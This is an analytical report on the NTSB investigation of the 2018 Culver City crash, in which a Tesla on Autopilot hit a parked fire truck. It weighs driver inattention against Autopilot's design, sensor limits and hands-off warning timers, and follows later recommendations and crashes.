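# The NTSB investigation of the 2018 Culver City Tesla Autopilot crash into a fire truck

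## The crash and what the NTSB found

On January 22, 2018, a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit the back of a fire truck that was stopped across a carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. The crash injured no one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, issued its findings nineteen months later in an accident brief, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). It attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the car's automation, an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system against Tesla's guidance.

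The NTSB cannot regulate carmakers. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 to keep its investigations independent, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. It issues a formal statement of why an accident happened, called the probable cause, and makes safety recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the agency that can investigate vehicle defects and require recalls. It later opened its own investigations of Teslas that hit emergency vehicles.

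The NTSB chooses which highway accidents to investigate, because the statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, limits its duty to those that "the Board selects". A collision without injuries was an unusual choice. Of the six crashes in the NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*, a list last updated in April 2026, Culver City is the only one in which nobody died. The agency was interested in the crash because it involved Autopilot. This was its second inquiry into an Autopilot crash, and Insurance Journal's *Tesla Autopilot Crash with Parked Fire Truck in Los Angeles Under Investigation* (2018) described the case as a chance to look at wider safety questions about automated driving.

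Autopilot is a Level 2 system, on a scale that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A Level 2 system steers and controls speed together, while the driver must supervise at all times and be ready to take over. Four pieces of Tesla's technology matter in this crash:

- **Traffic-Aware Cruise Control** holds a speed that the driver sets or, behind a slower vehicle, a set time gap to that vehicle.
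- **Autosteer** keeps the car centred in its lane. It works only when the cruise control is already on, and the two together make up Autopilot.
- **Forward collision warning** gives a visual and audible alert when a collision ahead is likely. It does not brake.
- **Automatic emergency braking** is separate from Autopilot and applies the brakes when its software calculates that a collision is imminent.

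Autosteer also measured steering torque, the turning force a driver's hands put on the wheel. Tesla used this torque as its sign that the driver was paying attention. After a set time without torque, the car displayed a hands-off warning.

### The scene

The driver, a 47-year-old man, was commuting in heavy traffic from Woodland Hills to his job in Los Angeles. He had switched on Autopilot after entering the carpool lane, the leftmost southbound lane, which California allowed electric cars to use with only one occupant.

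Emergency services were responding to an earlier collision between a car and a motorcycle on the northbound side of the freeway. On the southbound side, across a concrete barrier, a California Highway Patrol vehicle was parked on the left shoulder, and a Culver City fire truck was parked nearby, diagonally across the carpool lane. The truck was empty because its crew was working at the earlier crash. Both vehicles had their emergency lights flashing. When investigators examined the truck two days later, all its lights still worked, including one whose lens the Tesla had crushed.

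At about 8:40 a.m. the Tesla struck the truck's left rear corner. The NTSB's earlier *Factual Report of Investigation*, which collects the raw findings, gives the car's weight as 4,300 pounds and the truck's as 37,100. The impact crushed the front of the car back to the wall between the engine bay and the cabin and pushed the dashboard against the steering wheel. Two airbags deployed in front of the driver, whose seat belt showed wear from the crash.

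### The last 15 seconds

The car's data log allowed the NTSB to reconstruct the approach in some detail. Times count back from the impact.

- **15 to 8 seconds.** The Tesla accelerated from 9 to 18 mph behind a first vehicle, at a distance of 30 to 46 feet.
- **7 to 4 seconds.** It now followed a second vehicle, which the driver remembered as a large SUV or pickup truck. The Tesla held 21 mph while the vehicle ahead slowed, and the gap shrank from 148 to 108 feet.
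- **4 to 3 seconds.** The second vehicle moved right, out of the carpool lane, to go around the fire truck. The Tesla stayed in the lane.
- **Last 3 seconds.** With no vehicle to follow, the cruise control accelerated toward its set speed of 80 mph.
- **0.49 second.** The system detected a stationary object in the car's path, and the forward collision warning lit up and sounded.
- **Impact.** The car hit the truck at 30.9 mph. The emergency braking had not activated, and the log shows no braking or steering by the driver.

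Engineers call this a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary obstacle. According to data from the investigation's public docket, excerpted in InsideEVs' *The Four Sides Of A Tesla Autopilot Crash Are Revealed By NTSB*, the vehicle ahead changed lanes 4.1 seconds before impact, and the truck was 34.4 metres (113 feet) ahead of the Tesla 3 seconds before impact. These figures are consistent, since a car that accelerates evenly from 21 to 30.9 mph over three seconds covers just under 35 metres.

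They also show how late the fire truck came into view. Four seconds before impact, with the Tesla moving at 21 mph (about 31 feet per second), the truck was some 144 feet away and the rear of the vehicle in front was 108 feet away. That vehicle had therefore stayed in the lane until its rear bumper was only about 35 feet from the fire truck.

### Why the car sped up and did not brake

The cruise control accelerated as it normally would in an open lane. It had one mode for an open lane and another for a lane with a slower vehicle, and it chose between them based on whether the sensors had detected a vehicle to follow. After the SUV or pickup left the lane, the sensors detected no vehicle to follow. InsideEVs adds that three seconds before impact, the nearest vehicle Autopilot had detected was 120 metres away. If that figure is right, the sensors had detected traffic beyond the fire truck but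 not the truck itself. Either way, the software treated the lane as open and sped up from 21 mph toward the 80 mph the driver had set about five minutes earlier.

Speeding up from 21 mph to 30.9 mph made the crash considerably worse. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so the car hit with more than twice the energy it would have had at 21 mph.

A system with a radar and a camera can miss a fire truck because of how it filters what it senses. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the trade publication Carrier Management (2019) that the radars typically used for automated braking do not distinguish very well between a road sign and a stopped vehicle. A car that braked for every stationary object would constantly brake unnecessarily, so designers accept that the system will miss some stopped vehicles in exchange for fewer false alarms.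 False alarms are also dangerous, and more than 80 drivers of Nissan's Rogue had complained to regulators about unprompted emergency braking. Moving vehicles are much easier to detect, which is why the same sensors could follow traffic competently for minutes before the crash.

In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead hides the obstacle until it moves out of the way, which also leaves the software a few seconds or less to classify the obstacle. Tesla's owner's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle in this situation, particularly at speeds above 50 mph, but this car was traveling at 21 mph.

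Tesla told the NTSB that the emergency braking also required both the radar and the camera to detect the threat, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent a match. A fire truck parked at an angle is a plausible example, though the NTSB did not identify its shape as the reason the brakes did not engage. Speed does not explain the failure, since the factual report gives the system's working range as 5 to 85 mph.

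In the docket passage that InsideEVs quotes, Tesla said the braking was switched on but that half a second probably left too little time for it to act. This is a fair account of the last half second, but it doesn't explain why the car detected the truck so late. The car was about 22 feet from the truck at detection, and even braking at 1 g, close to the limit for a road car, would have slowed it by only about 11 mph in the time left. The truck had already been exposed for some three seconds, and the NTSB offered only the general difficulty of cut-outs as an explanation for the delay.

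Other manufacturers' cars also had difficulty with cut-outs. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, included them in a preliminary evaluation of ten models in 2018 and found them among the most demanding tests. Carrier Management reported that the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, BMW 5 Series and Nissan Leaf gave the driver "limited" or "very limited" help in such situations. The Tesla that crashed had the older, first-generation Autopilot hardware and a single forward-facing camera. Tesla said that its cars built since 2016 handled cut-outs better.

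### The evidence and its gaps

Nearly every number in this account comes from Tesla, the company whose product was under investigation. The car had no event data recorder, the device investigators normally use to determine speed and braking after a crash. Tesla instead downloaded the operating data over a wireless connection and gave them to the NTSB on request. There is no sign that the data were wrong, and they are unfavorable to Tesla, since they show the car accelerating into a fire truck and warning the driver half a second before impact. They are also consistent with the driver's memory that the vehicle ahead changed lanes just before the crash.

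The most damaging gap in the evidence is the missing camera data. Investigators removed the forward-facing camera, the radar and the central computer and sent them to Washington for analysis, but the NTSB recorded in its final brief that camera data "were not available". Without them, nobody can tell whether the camera failed to detect the truck, whether the camera detected it and the radar did not, or whether the two detections were not matched in time. Nor can anyone test whether sun glare played a part. The driver told investigators that Autopilot worked badly when he drove toward the sun, and Tesla acknowledged that glare could degrade its sensors.

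Some of the other evidence is thin as well:

- Highway Patrol officers saw no signs of impairment in the driver, but nobody carried out toxicology tests.
- Investigators found nothing wrong with the car's brakes, but the crash had damaged them too badly for a working test, so this rests on an inspection of the parts.
- Tesla's staff, and not the NTSB's, obtained the written statement of the one outside witness to the driver's behaviour.

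The driver told investigators that he had set the cruise control to 65 mph and believed he was travelling close to that speed, but the log shows a setting of 80 mph and speeds between 4 and 24 mph in the moments before the crash. InsideEVs argues that the high setting made the car accelerate as much as it did. That is doubtful, because the car would also have accelerated from 21 mph with a setting of 65 mph, and nothing published shows that it would have done so more gently.

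Press reports also gave the speed as 65 mph, more than twice the real impact speed. On the day of the crash, the Culver City firefighters' union wrote on Twitter that a Tesla "traveling at 65 mph" had struck their engine, and CBS News' *Tesla In Autopilot Mode Hits Fire Truck; No Injuries Reported* (2018) reproduced the post. Gray (2018), in *Tesla Model S on ‘Autopilot’ Crashes into Fire Engine on Los Angeles*, stated the figure as fact the next day. The car actually hit with less than a quarter of the energy it would have had at 65 mph, which helps explain why the driver walked away. The union may have got the number from the driver, who gave investigators the same one, or from the posted speed limit, which was also 65 mph.

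*Federal safety board is investigating Tesla freeway crash* (Krisher and Durbin, 2018) reported that the Highway Patrol could not at first verify the driver's statement that he had switched on Autopilot. Data downloaded from the car later showed that Autopilot had been on continuously for the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds before the crash.

The NTSB's documents contain mistakes, but none affects the 15-second sequence. The factual report gives the day of the crash as Thursday, but January 22, 2018 was a Monday. It also places the site about 1,000 feet south of Washington Boulevard, while the final brief places it 350 feet north. The factual report lists six earlier crashes for the driver from an insurance database, the last in 2006, while the brief reports that he had no crash history.

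### The probable cause and its legal standing

The NTSB named three things as the probable cause:

1. The driver did not respond to the stationary fire truck, because of inattention and overreliance on the car's driver assistance. Overreliance means trusting automation beyond what it can do and so ceasing to supervise it.
2. Autopilot's design "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task".
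3. The driver used the system in ways inconsistent with Tesla's guidance and warnings.

Two of the three factors concern the driver, but the NTSB did not rank them or say how much each contributed. The second factor concerns only how Autopilot let the driver's attention lapse. The probable cause does not mention the system's failure to detect the truck, although much of the brief's analysis discusses it. The NTSB treated that failure as a known limitation of the technology, one that an attentive driver was supposed to compensate for.

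The NTSB released most of its technical data on Tuesday, September 3, 2019, and the brief the next day, as Consumer Reports (2019) reported. A Reuters story in The Star (2019) also dates the finding to September 4. Some accounts mistakenly give August 22, the date on the brief, as the day of publication.

The NTSB's finding is not legally binding. Federal regulations define NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings without adverse parties, and the current wording, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, rules out determining the "rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". The NTSB therefore did not declare Autopilot's design defective when it named the design as part of the probable cause. Only NHTSA could do that, and at the time of the crash it had no recall on record related to the car's operation.

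The statute, in the official text at GovInfo, also bars any part of an NTSB report, including this finding, from being admitted as evidence or used in a civil action for damages that arises from a matter in the report. Courts have enforced this strictly. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was still admissible. The federal court struck the report anyway, along with the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

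## The case that the driver was responsible

Tesla's position has changed little since the crash. Within a day, the company said that Autopilot is "intended for use only with a fully attentive driver", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018). In its filing for a December 2023 recall, which NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) discusses, Tesla wrote more explicitly that when Autosteer is on, "the driver is the operator of the vehicle" and is responsible for its movement at all times.

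The argument is that a driver using a Level 2 system must still watch the road. Tesla had said so in writing, and this driver understood it but did not watch. On this view, it matters little that the sensors missed the fire truck, because he was responsible for catching what they missed. The California Highway Patrol concluded, in a report quoted by InsideEVs, that he caused the collision by driving at an unsafe speed for the traffic conditions.

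### What the driver was doing

The driver told a Highway Patrol officer after the crash that the car's radio had distracted him. He was less sure in his NTSB interview: "Maybe I was changing the radio, maybe not." He said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with one hand resting on his knee and touching the bottom of the steering wheel. He could not remember whether he was holding the coffee or the bagel when the car crashed.

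The driver also said that he was looking forward and saw the large vehicle ahead move right, but never saw the fire truck. If he saw the lane change, he was watching the road three or four seconds before impact. He then either looked away or looked toward the truck without noticing it.

The driver's memory is weak evidence. He was wrong about his speed. The Register's *Tesla Autopilot crash driver may have been eating a bagel* (2019) also quotes him as saying the car "didn't ask me to hold the wheel" that day, but the car's log shows several such warnings in the last 14 minutes before the crash.

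The most damaging account comes from a passenger in a Toyota Prius in the next lane. Transport Topics' *Tesla Driver Seen Gazing Down Before 2018 Crash on Autopilot* (2019) quotes part of the passenger's written statement. The passenger wrote that the driver "wasn't watching the road ahead at all" and described his head as leaning far forward, apparently toward a phone or other device in his left hand. The driver denied using his phone. His phone records show no call or text in the minutes before the crash, but they cannot show whether he was handling the phone or using an app.

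Tesla's staff obtained this statement, and Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Let Driver Keep Hands Off Wheel A Whole Lot* argues that the company would only have sought it out because it pointed to driver error. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the statement false. The passenger put the Tesla's speed at 30 to 40 mph, much closer to the logged 30.9 mph than the driver's figure of 65 was. But he could easily have been wrong about the phone, because he was looking across the car at the driver's far hand, which may have held a coffee or a bagel.

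The NTSB inferred that the driver was inattentive mainly from his failure to brake or steer and his statement that he never saw the truck. It listed the bagel, the coffee and the radio as potential distractions but left out the phone, so the case against him does not depend on phone use.

InsideEVs reports that the Prius's occupants had also been using the carpool lane, noticed the fire truck and were moving right to avoid it when the Tesla passed them. The driver of the SUV or pickup avoided the fire truck too, so at least two other drivers dealt with the same obstacle in the same lane.

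### What he knew and what Tesla had told him

The driver had owned the car for about six months. It was his first car with a system that both steered and controlled speed. He had researched the technology and chosen a Tesla because of it. He bought the car from a private seller and received the owner's manual but did not read it. A salesman at a Tesla dealership showed him how to use Autopilot.

The driver already knew the manual's main point, that the car did not fully drive itself. He told investigators that "Autopilot" was the wrong name for this reason, and he called the system "a very good cruise control" with some more advanced technology. When the investigator asked whether he had learned this from the crash, he said he had always known it.

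The driver had also seen Autopilot become confused in direct sunlight and when a vehicle in front changed lanes, according to KSL's *A life and death question for regulators*, which draws on the interview transcript. He told the NTSB that he would probably not use it when driving toward the sun, and that he liked it best in carpool lanes because vehicles ahead rarely change lanes there. On the morning of the crash, he was driving into the sun with Autopilot on, and the vehicle ahead changed lanes. This is probably the strongest point in Tesla's favour, since he knew from experience that both conditions could cause trouble.

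He also said that technicians had replaced the car's camera twice and its radar once. These repairs raise the possibility of a faulty sensor, which cannot be ruled out without the missing camera data. But they also gave the driver an extra reason to keep watching the road.

The manual described the cruise control as "not a collision warning or avoidance system" and told drivers never to depend on it to slow the car adequately. It told drivers using Autosteer, "You must keep your hands on the steering wheel at all times". It warned that ignoring these instructions could lead to serious injury or death. The cruise control could brake at no more than 0.5 g, about half of what a road car can manage, so a harder stop required the driver or the separate emergency braking.

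The manual's warning about cut-outs describes this crash almost exactly, except for the speed. Tesla cautioned drivers especially about times when the car was going "over 50 mph" and the vehicle ahead left the lane. Tesla can point out that "especially" does not exclude lower speeds, but a reader who used Autopilot in slow traffic could reasonably have concluded that the danger was mainly at high speeds.

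The NTSB's factual report paraphrases the warning with "or" in place of "and", which would mean that a lead vehicle moving out of the lane creates a special danger at any speed. The final brief quotes the manual directly, so "and" is the better reading.

The wording cannot have misled a driver who never read it. It matters more to the question of whether Tesla had done enough to inform its customers, which also applies to other carmakers. According to Funk (2026), in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer*, Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chair, has complained that companies disclose their systems' trouble with stationary objects only in manuals that many people do not read cover to cover.

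### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

The NTSB wrote that an attentive driver "could have taken evasive action to avoid or mitigate the collision". Its brief includes no calculation, so the figures here are this report's estimates.

The estimate starts three seconds before impact, when the vehicle ahead had left the lane. If the Tesla accelerated steadily, it was then about 114 feet from the truck, traveling at 21 mph and gaining about 3.3 mph every second. The estimate assumes that the car keeps accelerating until the driver reacts and that he then brakes at 0.7 g, firm braking on a dry road. The braking distance is the square of the car's speed when braking begins, divided by twice the deceleration.

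| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Speed when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 26 ft | 24 mph | Stops after 53 ft |
| 1.5 s | 52 ft | 26 mph | Stops after 84 ft |
| 2.0 s | 71 ft | 28 mph | Stops after 108 ft |
| 2.5 s | 92 ft | 29 mph | Hits the truck at about 20 mph |

A driver who reacted within about 2.1 seconds would have avoided the truck. Even with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the impact would have had only about 40 percent of the energy of the real one. The NTSB's claim that the driver had time to "avoid or mitigate" the crash therefore looks right.

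*Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (2021) measured how quickly drivers responded to a takeover request at 30 and 50 km/h, close to the Tesla's speeds at the start and end of those three seconds. Drivers with no other task took about 0.8 seconds on average. With a task that occupied both eyes and hands, they took 1.59 seconds at 30 km/h and 1.35 seconds at 50 km/h.

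The drivers in the study, however, were responding to an alert. The Culver City driver got his only collision warning 0.49 second before impact, about 22 feet from the truck. Even the fastest average response time in the study was longer, at 0.76 second. The warning came too late to help any driver, so he had to notice the truck himself.

A single reaction time is also a crude way to describe braking. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 real takeovers from 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They model braking as a response to looming, which is how fast a driver closes on an obstacle relative to the distance left. At Culver City the looming was modest at first, so a driver might well have hesitated before braking hard. Three seconds before impact, the Tesla would have needed 3.7 seconds to reach the truck at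 its current speed, and a second and a half later, only 1.6.

Wang and Zhou also found that, in takeovers with braking, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. The estimate assumes immediate full braking, so it is somewhat generous. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has about 0.6 second left for braking force to build up.

But the estimate doesn't account for what a driver could have noticed earlier. The vehicle ahead began its lane change about four seconds before impact. If a driver had started reacting then, even with the 2.5-second reaction time, the car would have stopped about 30 feet short of the truck. The vehicle ahead had also been slowing for several seconds. A police car with flashing lights stood before the fire truck, and some of the truck's own lights were on its upper rear corners, perhaps high enough to show above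 an SUV. Nobody has established when these lights became visible from the driver's seat, but they probably gave an attentive driver more than three seconds' warning. Steering was riskier because the Prius was close by; its passenger feared that the Tesla might swerve into them.

A more serious difficulty is that being attentive, if that means watching the road, would not have guaranteed that this driver braked. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested drivers on a track with highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, much as in Culver City. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed with their eyes on the object, even though researchers had used reminders to supervise and explicit instructions about the system's limits. These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Most drivers did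 avoid the crash, so the NTSB's claim that an attentive driver "could have" avoided the collision still stands.

### Tesla's claim that Autopilot makes drivers safer

After the NTSB published its finding, Tesla also said that owners had driven billions of miles with Autopilot and that its quarterly data showed "drivers using Autopilot remain safer than those operating without assistance" (Levin and Beene, 2019, *Tesla’s Autopilot System Was Partly to Blame for 2018 Crash*). Tesla added that the car repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility and blocks Autopilot if they ignore the warnings, and that the company had since adjusted the intervals between warnings.

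Tesla has kept publishing such figures. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Much of this sixfold difference could come from the roads and not from Autopilot, because Tesla intends Autosteer for controlled-access highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets.

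NHTSA reported in 2024 that Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that fire airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices, and only when the car has a cellular connection and an intact antenna. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed and concluded that the true crash rate with Autopilot on was uncertain.

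This objection may not invalidate Tesla's comparison of crashes with and without Autopilot, because if the company counts both in the same way, it misses minor crashes in both groups. The problem is worse when Tesla compares its cars with the national average. Senator Markey's office (2026) objected that the company's newer figures for Full Self-Driving, its more capable supervised system, compare Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed with federal counts of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. Tesla acknowledges that differences in data collection may skew the national average in either direction, and notes that many minor crashes are never reported to the police.

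NHTSA gave Tesla support in 2017, when it reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars fell by almost 40 percent after Autosteer was installed. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* disputes that figure and quotes a footnote in which NHTSA said that only about a third of the cars had accumulated mileage before installation. The figure also compares crash rates before and after drivers had Autosteer, rather than with it on and off.

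Autopilot could prevent many crashes overall and still make it easier for some drivers to stop watching the road, so even a sound statistic would not settle who was responsible at Culver City.

### Why he stopped watching

The evidence supports the finding that the driver failed to supervise the car, but it does not explain why he stopped paying attention when he knew that Autopilot could not drive by itself and had seen it struggle in the same conditions.

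KSL reports that the driver said in his interview that he had at first found it "a little scary" to sit back and let the car drive. His doubts eased over the following months as Autopilot followed other vehicles reliably. Each uneventful commute gave him less reason to watch, although the system's limits had not changed.

Knowing about those limits may not protect drivers much. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, knows as much as almost anyone about how such crashes happen. She said in March 2026 that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her own Level 2 car but avoids its lane-centering, because "I will get distracted".

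People tend to blame the driver. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 participants short descriptions of a crash in which a car suddenly signalled its driver to take over. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not blame him less. They blamed him about equally whether he had chosen to use the entertainment system or his mind had wandered.

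Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, since responsibility should depend partly on what a person was able to do. Tesla can fairly reply that in this case the driver reduced his own ability to respond by choosing to eat breakfast at the wheel. But that reply applies only to the distractions he chose, and minds also wander involuntarily during monotonous supervision.

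## The case that Autopilot's design was responsible

The case against Tesla's design starts from the premise that a Level 2 system is safe only while the driver watches the road, and that drivers with little to do predictably stop watching. If a maker can predict that attention will lapse, the car needs a way to detect the lapse and regain the driver's attention. Autopilot measured steering torque and started a timer whenever it stopped detecting any. At Culver City, the timer had run for 3 minutes and 41 seconds without triggering a warning when the car hit the fire truck.

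### The hands-off warning rules

Tesla explained the timing to the NTSB. On a divided highway such as Interstate 405, the crash car's software showed its first visual warning after the following times without torque:

- 3 minutes at more than 45 mph behind another vehicle
- 2 minutes at more than 45 mph with no vehicle ahead
- 10 minutes at 8 to 25 mph

If the driver still applied no torque, the car sounded a warning 15 seconds after the visual one and another 10 seconds later. It sounded a third after 5 more seconds and began slowing to a stop. Any detected torque cancelled the warnings and reset the count. These times assume a fairly straight road, no construction zone, no foot on the accelerator and no system errors. The NTSB gave no limit for speeds between 25 and 45 mph.

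Earlier Autopilot software was even more permissive. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), on a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida, describes a version that gave no hands-off warning at 45 mph or below, except on sharper curves. Tesla introduced the 10-minute limit in September 2016, a few months after that crash.

On the morning of the Culver City crash, Autopilot was on for 29 minutes and 4 seconds and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds, or about 4 percent of that time. In the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds, it detected them for 51 seconds. During that period it displayed four visual alerts and sounded one warning, which followed the first alert.

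All four alerts probably came in about the first ten minutes of that period, because an unanswered alert in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds would normally have led to another sound. Four alerts in ten minutes are too many for the 10-minute limit that applied at lower speeds, so the car was probably going faster than 45 mph for much of that time. Then traffic slowed, the limit rose to 10 minutes, and the warnings stopped. Tesla may have judged slow traffic less dangerous, and low-speed crashes usually cause less harm. But the car checked on the driver least in stop-and-go traffic, which he had told investigators was one of the places he usually used Autopilot.

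### What a shorter limit would have changed

By 2019, Tesla had cut the hands-off limit at speeds below 25 mph from 10 minutes to 2. The table shows when the warnings would have come under that limit, and under the 3-minute limit the crash car already used at higher speeds. Times are in seconds before impact, for a driver who never touched the wheel.

| Limit | Visual alert | First sound | Second sound | Third sound and slowdown |
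|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (actual) | None | None | None | None |
| 3 minutes | 41 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| 2 minutes | 101 | 86 | 76 | 71 |

The calculation assumes that the timer started when the car last detected torque and that one limit applied throughout. The NTSB reported that the car's speed fell below 25 mph during this period, but not for how long, so the real times could have differed.

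If the driver had ignored every warning under the 3-minute limit, the car would have begun to stop 11 seconds before impact. It was then going about 14 mph and was more than 300 feet from the truck, so even gentle braking would have stopped it well short.

He probably would not have ignored the warnings, though, because he had answered all four earlier alerts, three of them before any sound. A touch of the wheel would have silenced the new alert and restarted the timer, and under either limit the next alert would have been due after the crash. Under these rules, a driver who ignored every warning would have been safer than one who touched the wheel and went back to eating. He would have had one reminder, 41 or 101 seconds before impact, when the fire truck was still out of sight. It could have prevented the crash only if he had then kept watching the road, which he had not done after four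 reminders in the preceding minutes.

A much shorter limit on driving without hands on the wheel might have worked better. The Williston report describes a United Nations regulation for Europe, then due to take effect in early 2018, that required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled deactivation after a minute. Under that rule, this driver would have had up to 14 alerts in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. The alerts would probably have kept his hand on the wheel, but not necessarily his eyes on the road.

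### Steering torque as a measure of attention

The NTSB objected to using steering-wheel torque to measure driver engagement, regardless of the timer's length. After the Williston crash, it argued that driving is mainly a visual task and that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It called torque "a poor surrogate means" of determining engagement. Robert Sumwalt, then the agency's chairman, told the Senate that the measure was "misleading" (Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*).

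A torque sensor can also miss a driver whose hand is on the wheel. The Williston report states that the weight of a driver's hands is enough to register, but the Culver City driver said he touched the wheel only lightly. He may therefore have been touching it for longer than the 78 seconds in which the car detected torque. He also said that Autopilot sometimes disengaged when he held the wheel. If so, he had little reason to drive as the manual instructed, because a firm grip could switch the system off and a light one could go undetected.

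If steering wheel torque is a poor indicator of where a driver is looking, its absence in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds before the crash is weaker evidence of overreliance than the NTSB took it to be. The finding of inattention still holds, because the driver never braked or steered.

Better ways to monitor drivers existed in 2017. The Williston report notes that Cadillac's 2018 CT6 used a camera on the steering column to track the driver's head, and that Toyota had put eye tracking in Lexus cars. But Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo also sold Level 2 cars that relied on steering wheel torque, so Tesla's choice was common. A software update also could not have added a driver-facing camera to a 2014 car.

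Tesla could have shortened the timer with a software update. It had updated this car's software wirelessly on December 28, 2017, less than four weeks before the crash, but the new version still had the 10-minute limit.

### What Tesla already knew

The design argument depends heavily on foreseeable misuse, which is improper use that a maker could have expected from the way it designed a product. The Williston crash is the main evidence that Tesla could have expected what happened in Culver City.

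On May 7, 2016, a Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph into the side of a semitrailer that was turning across its path, killing the car's driver. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of his trip and detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. He responded to repeated warnings by touching the wheel briefly. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by permitting "prolonged disengagement".

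In a September 2017 report, published four months before the Culver City crash, the NTSB asked six makers of Level 2 cars, including Tesla, to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and to alert them when they were not (recommendation H-17-42). The NTSB also asked makers to block their systems on unsuitable roads, but that recommendation did not apply to the Culver City crash because Tesla considered a divided highway like Interstate 405 appropriate for Autopilot.

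Four months is not long to redesign a monitoring system, and Tesla had already tightened its timer once, but its later conduct is harder to defend. Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo all replied to the NTSB about H-17-42, while Tesla did not. An NTSB spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that most recipients respond within the prescribed 90 days and that Tesla's silence was "not the norm". In October 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the company had still not responded after four years (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

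Tesla did explain its position on the companion recommendation. Sumwalt testified that the company thought limits on where drivers can use a system didn't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. This fits Tesla's view that the driver is responsible for everything the car does, but it doesn't address what a manufacturer should do when it knows that many drivers won't supervise the system.

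Recommendation H-17-42 is still open. As of March 2026, the NTSB rated the responses of five makers acceptable and that of one unnamed maker, almost certainly Tesla, unacceptable. The ratings partly reflect how the makers corresponded with the NTSB, however. In 2019 the other five earned "acceptable" by describing their existing systems and the improvements they were considering, while Tesla had shortened its low-speed limit but had not answered the NTSB's letter. More than eight years after making the recommendation, the NTSB has not closed it for any of those five.

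### From Culver City to Mountain View

The NTSB made no new recommendation after the Culver City crash. Its brief repeated an earlier one, H-17-42, and noted that Tesla had not replied to it. The agency then used the crash as evidence in its larger investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018.

In the March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph while the driver was probably playing a game on his phone. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" as a contributing factor and includes Culver City among the earlier crashes that investigators reviewed for common problems.

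In 2020, the NTSB turned to the regulator with three recommendations about driver monitoring and misuse:

- H-20-2 asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and the foreseeability of misuse posed an unreasonable risk, and to enforce a remedy if it found a defect.
- H-20-3 asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International, an engineering standards body. The standards were to account for foreseeable misuse.
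- H-20-4 asked NHTSA to require monitoring that met those standards in all new Level 2 cars.

NHTSA (2020) replied that Level 2 systems require an attentive driver and that it had not found a defect investigation of Autopilot warranted. It asked the NTSB to close recommendation H-20-2, but the NTSB kept it open. NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021. It offered continued research on monitoring standards, but by 2026 it still had no standard, and it told the NTSB that SAE International had shown little interest in helping write one. The European Union, by contrast, has required distraction warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

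### Would watching the driver's eyes have worked?

Two later crashes involved cars with the obvious remedy, a camera that watches the driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines these collisions, which involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es in early 2024. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on approved highways and monitors the driver's gaze. In each case, the vehicle ahead swerved around stopped traffic, and neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The crashes killed the drivers of three stopped vehicles. The report cites Culver City as one of the earlier crashes in which drivers stopped monitoring the automation.

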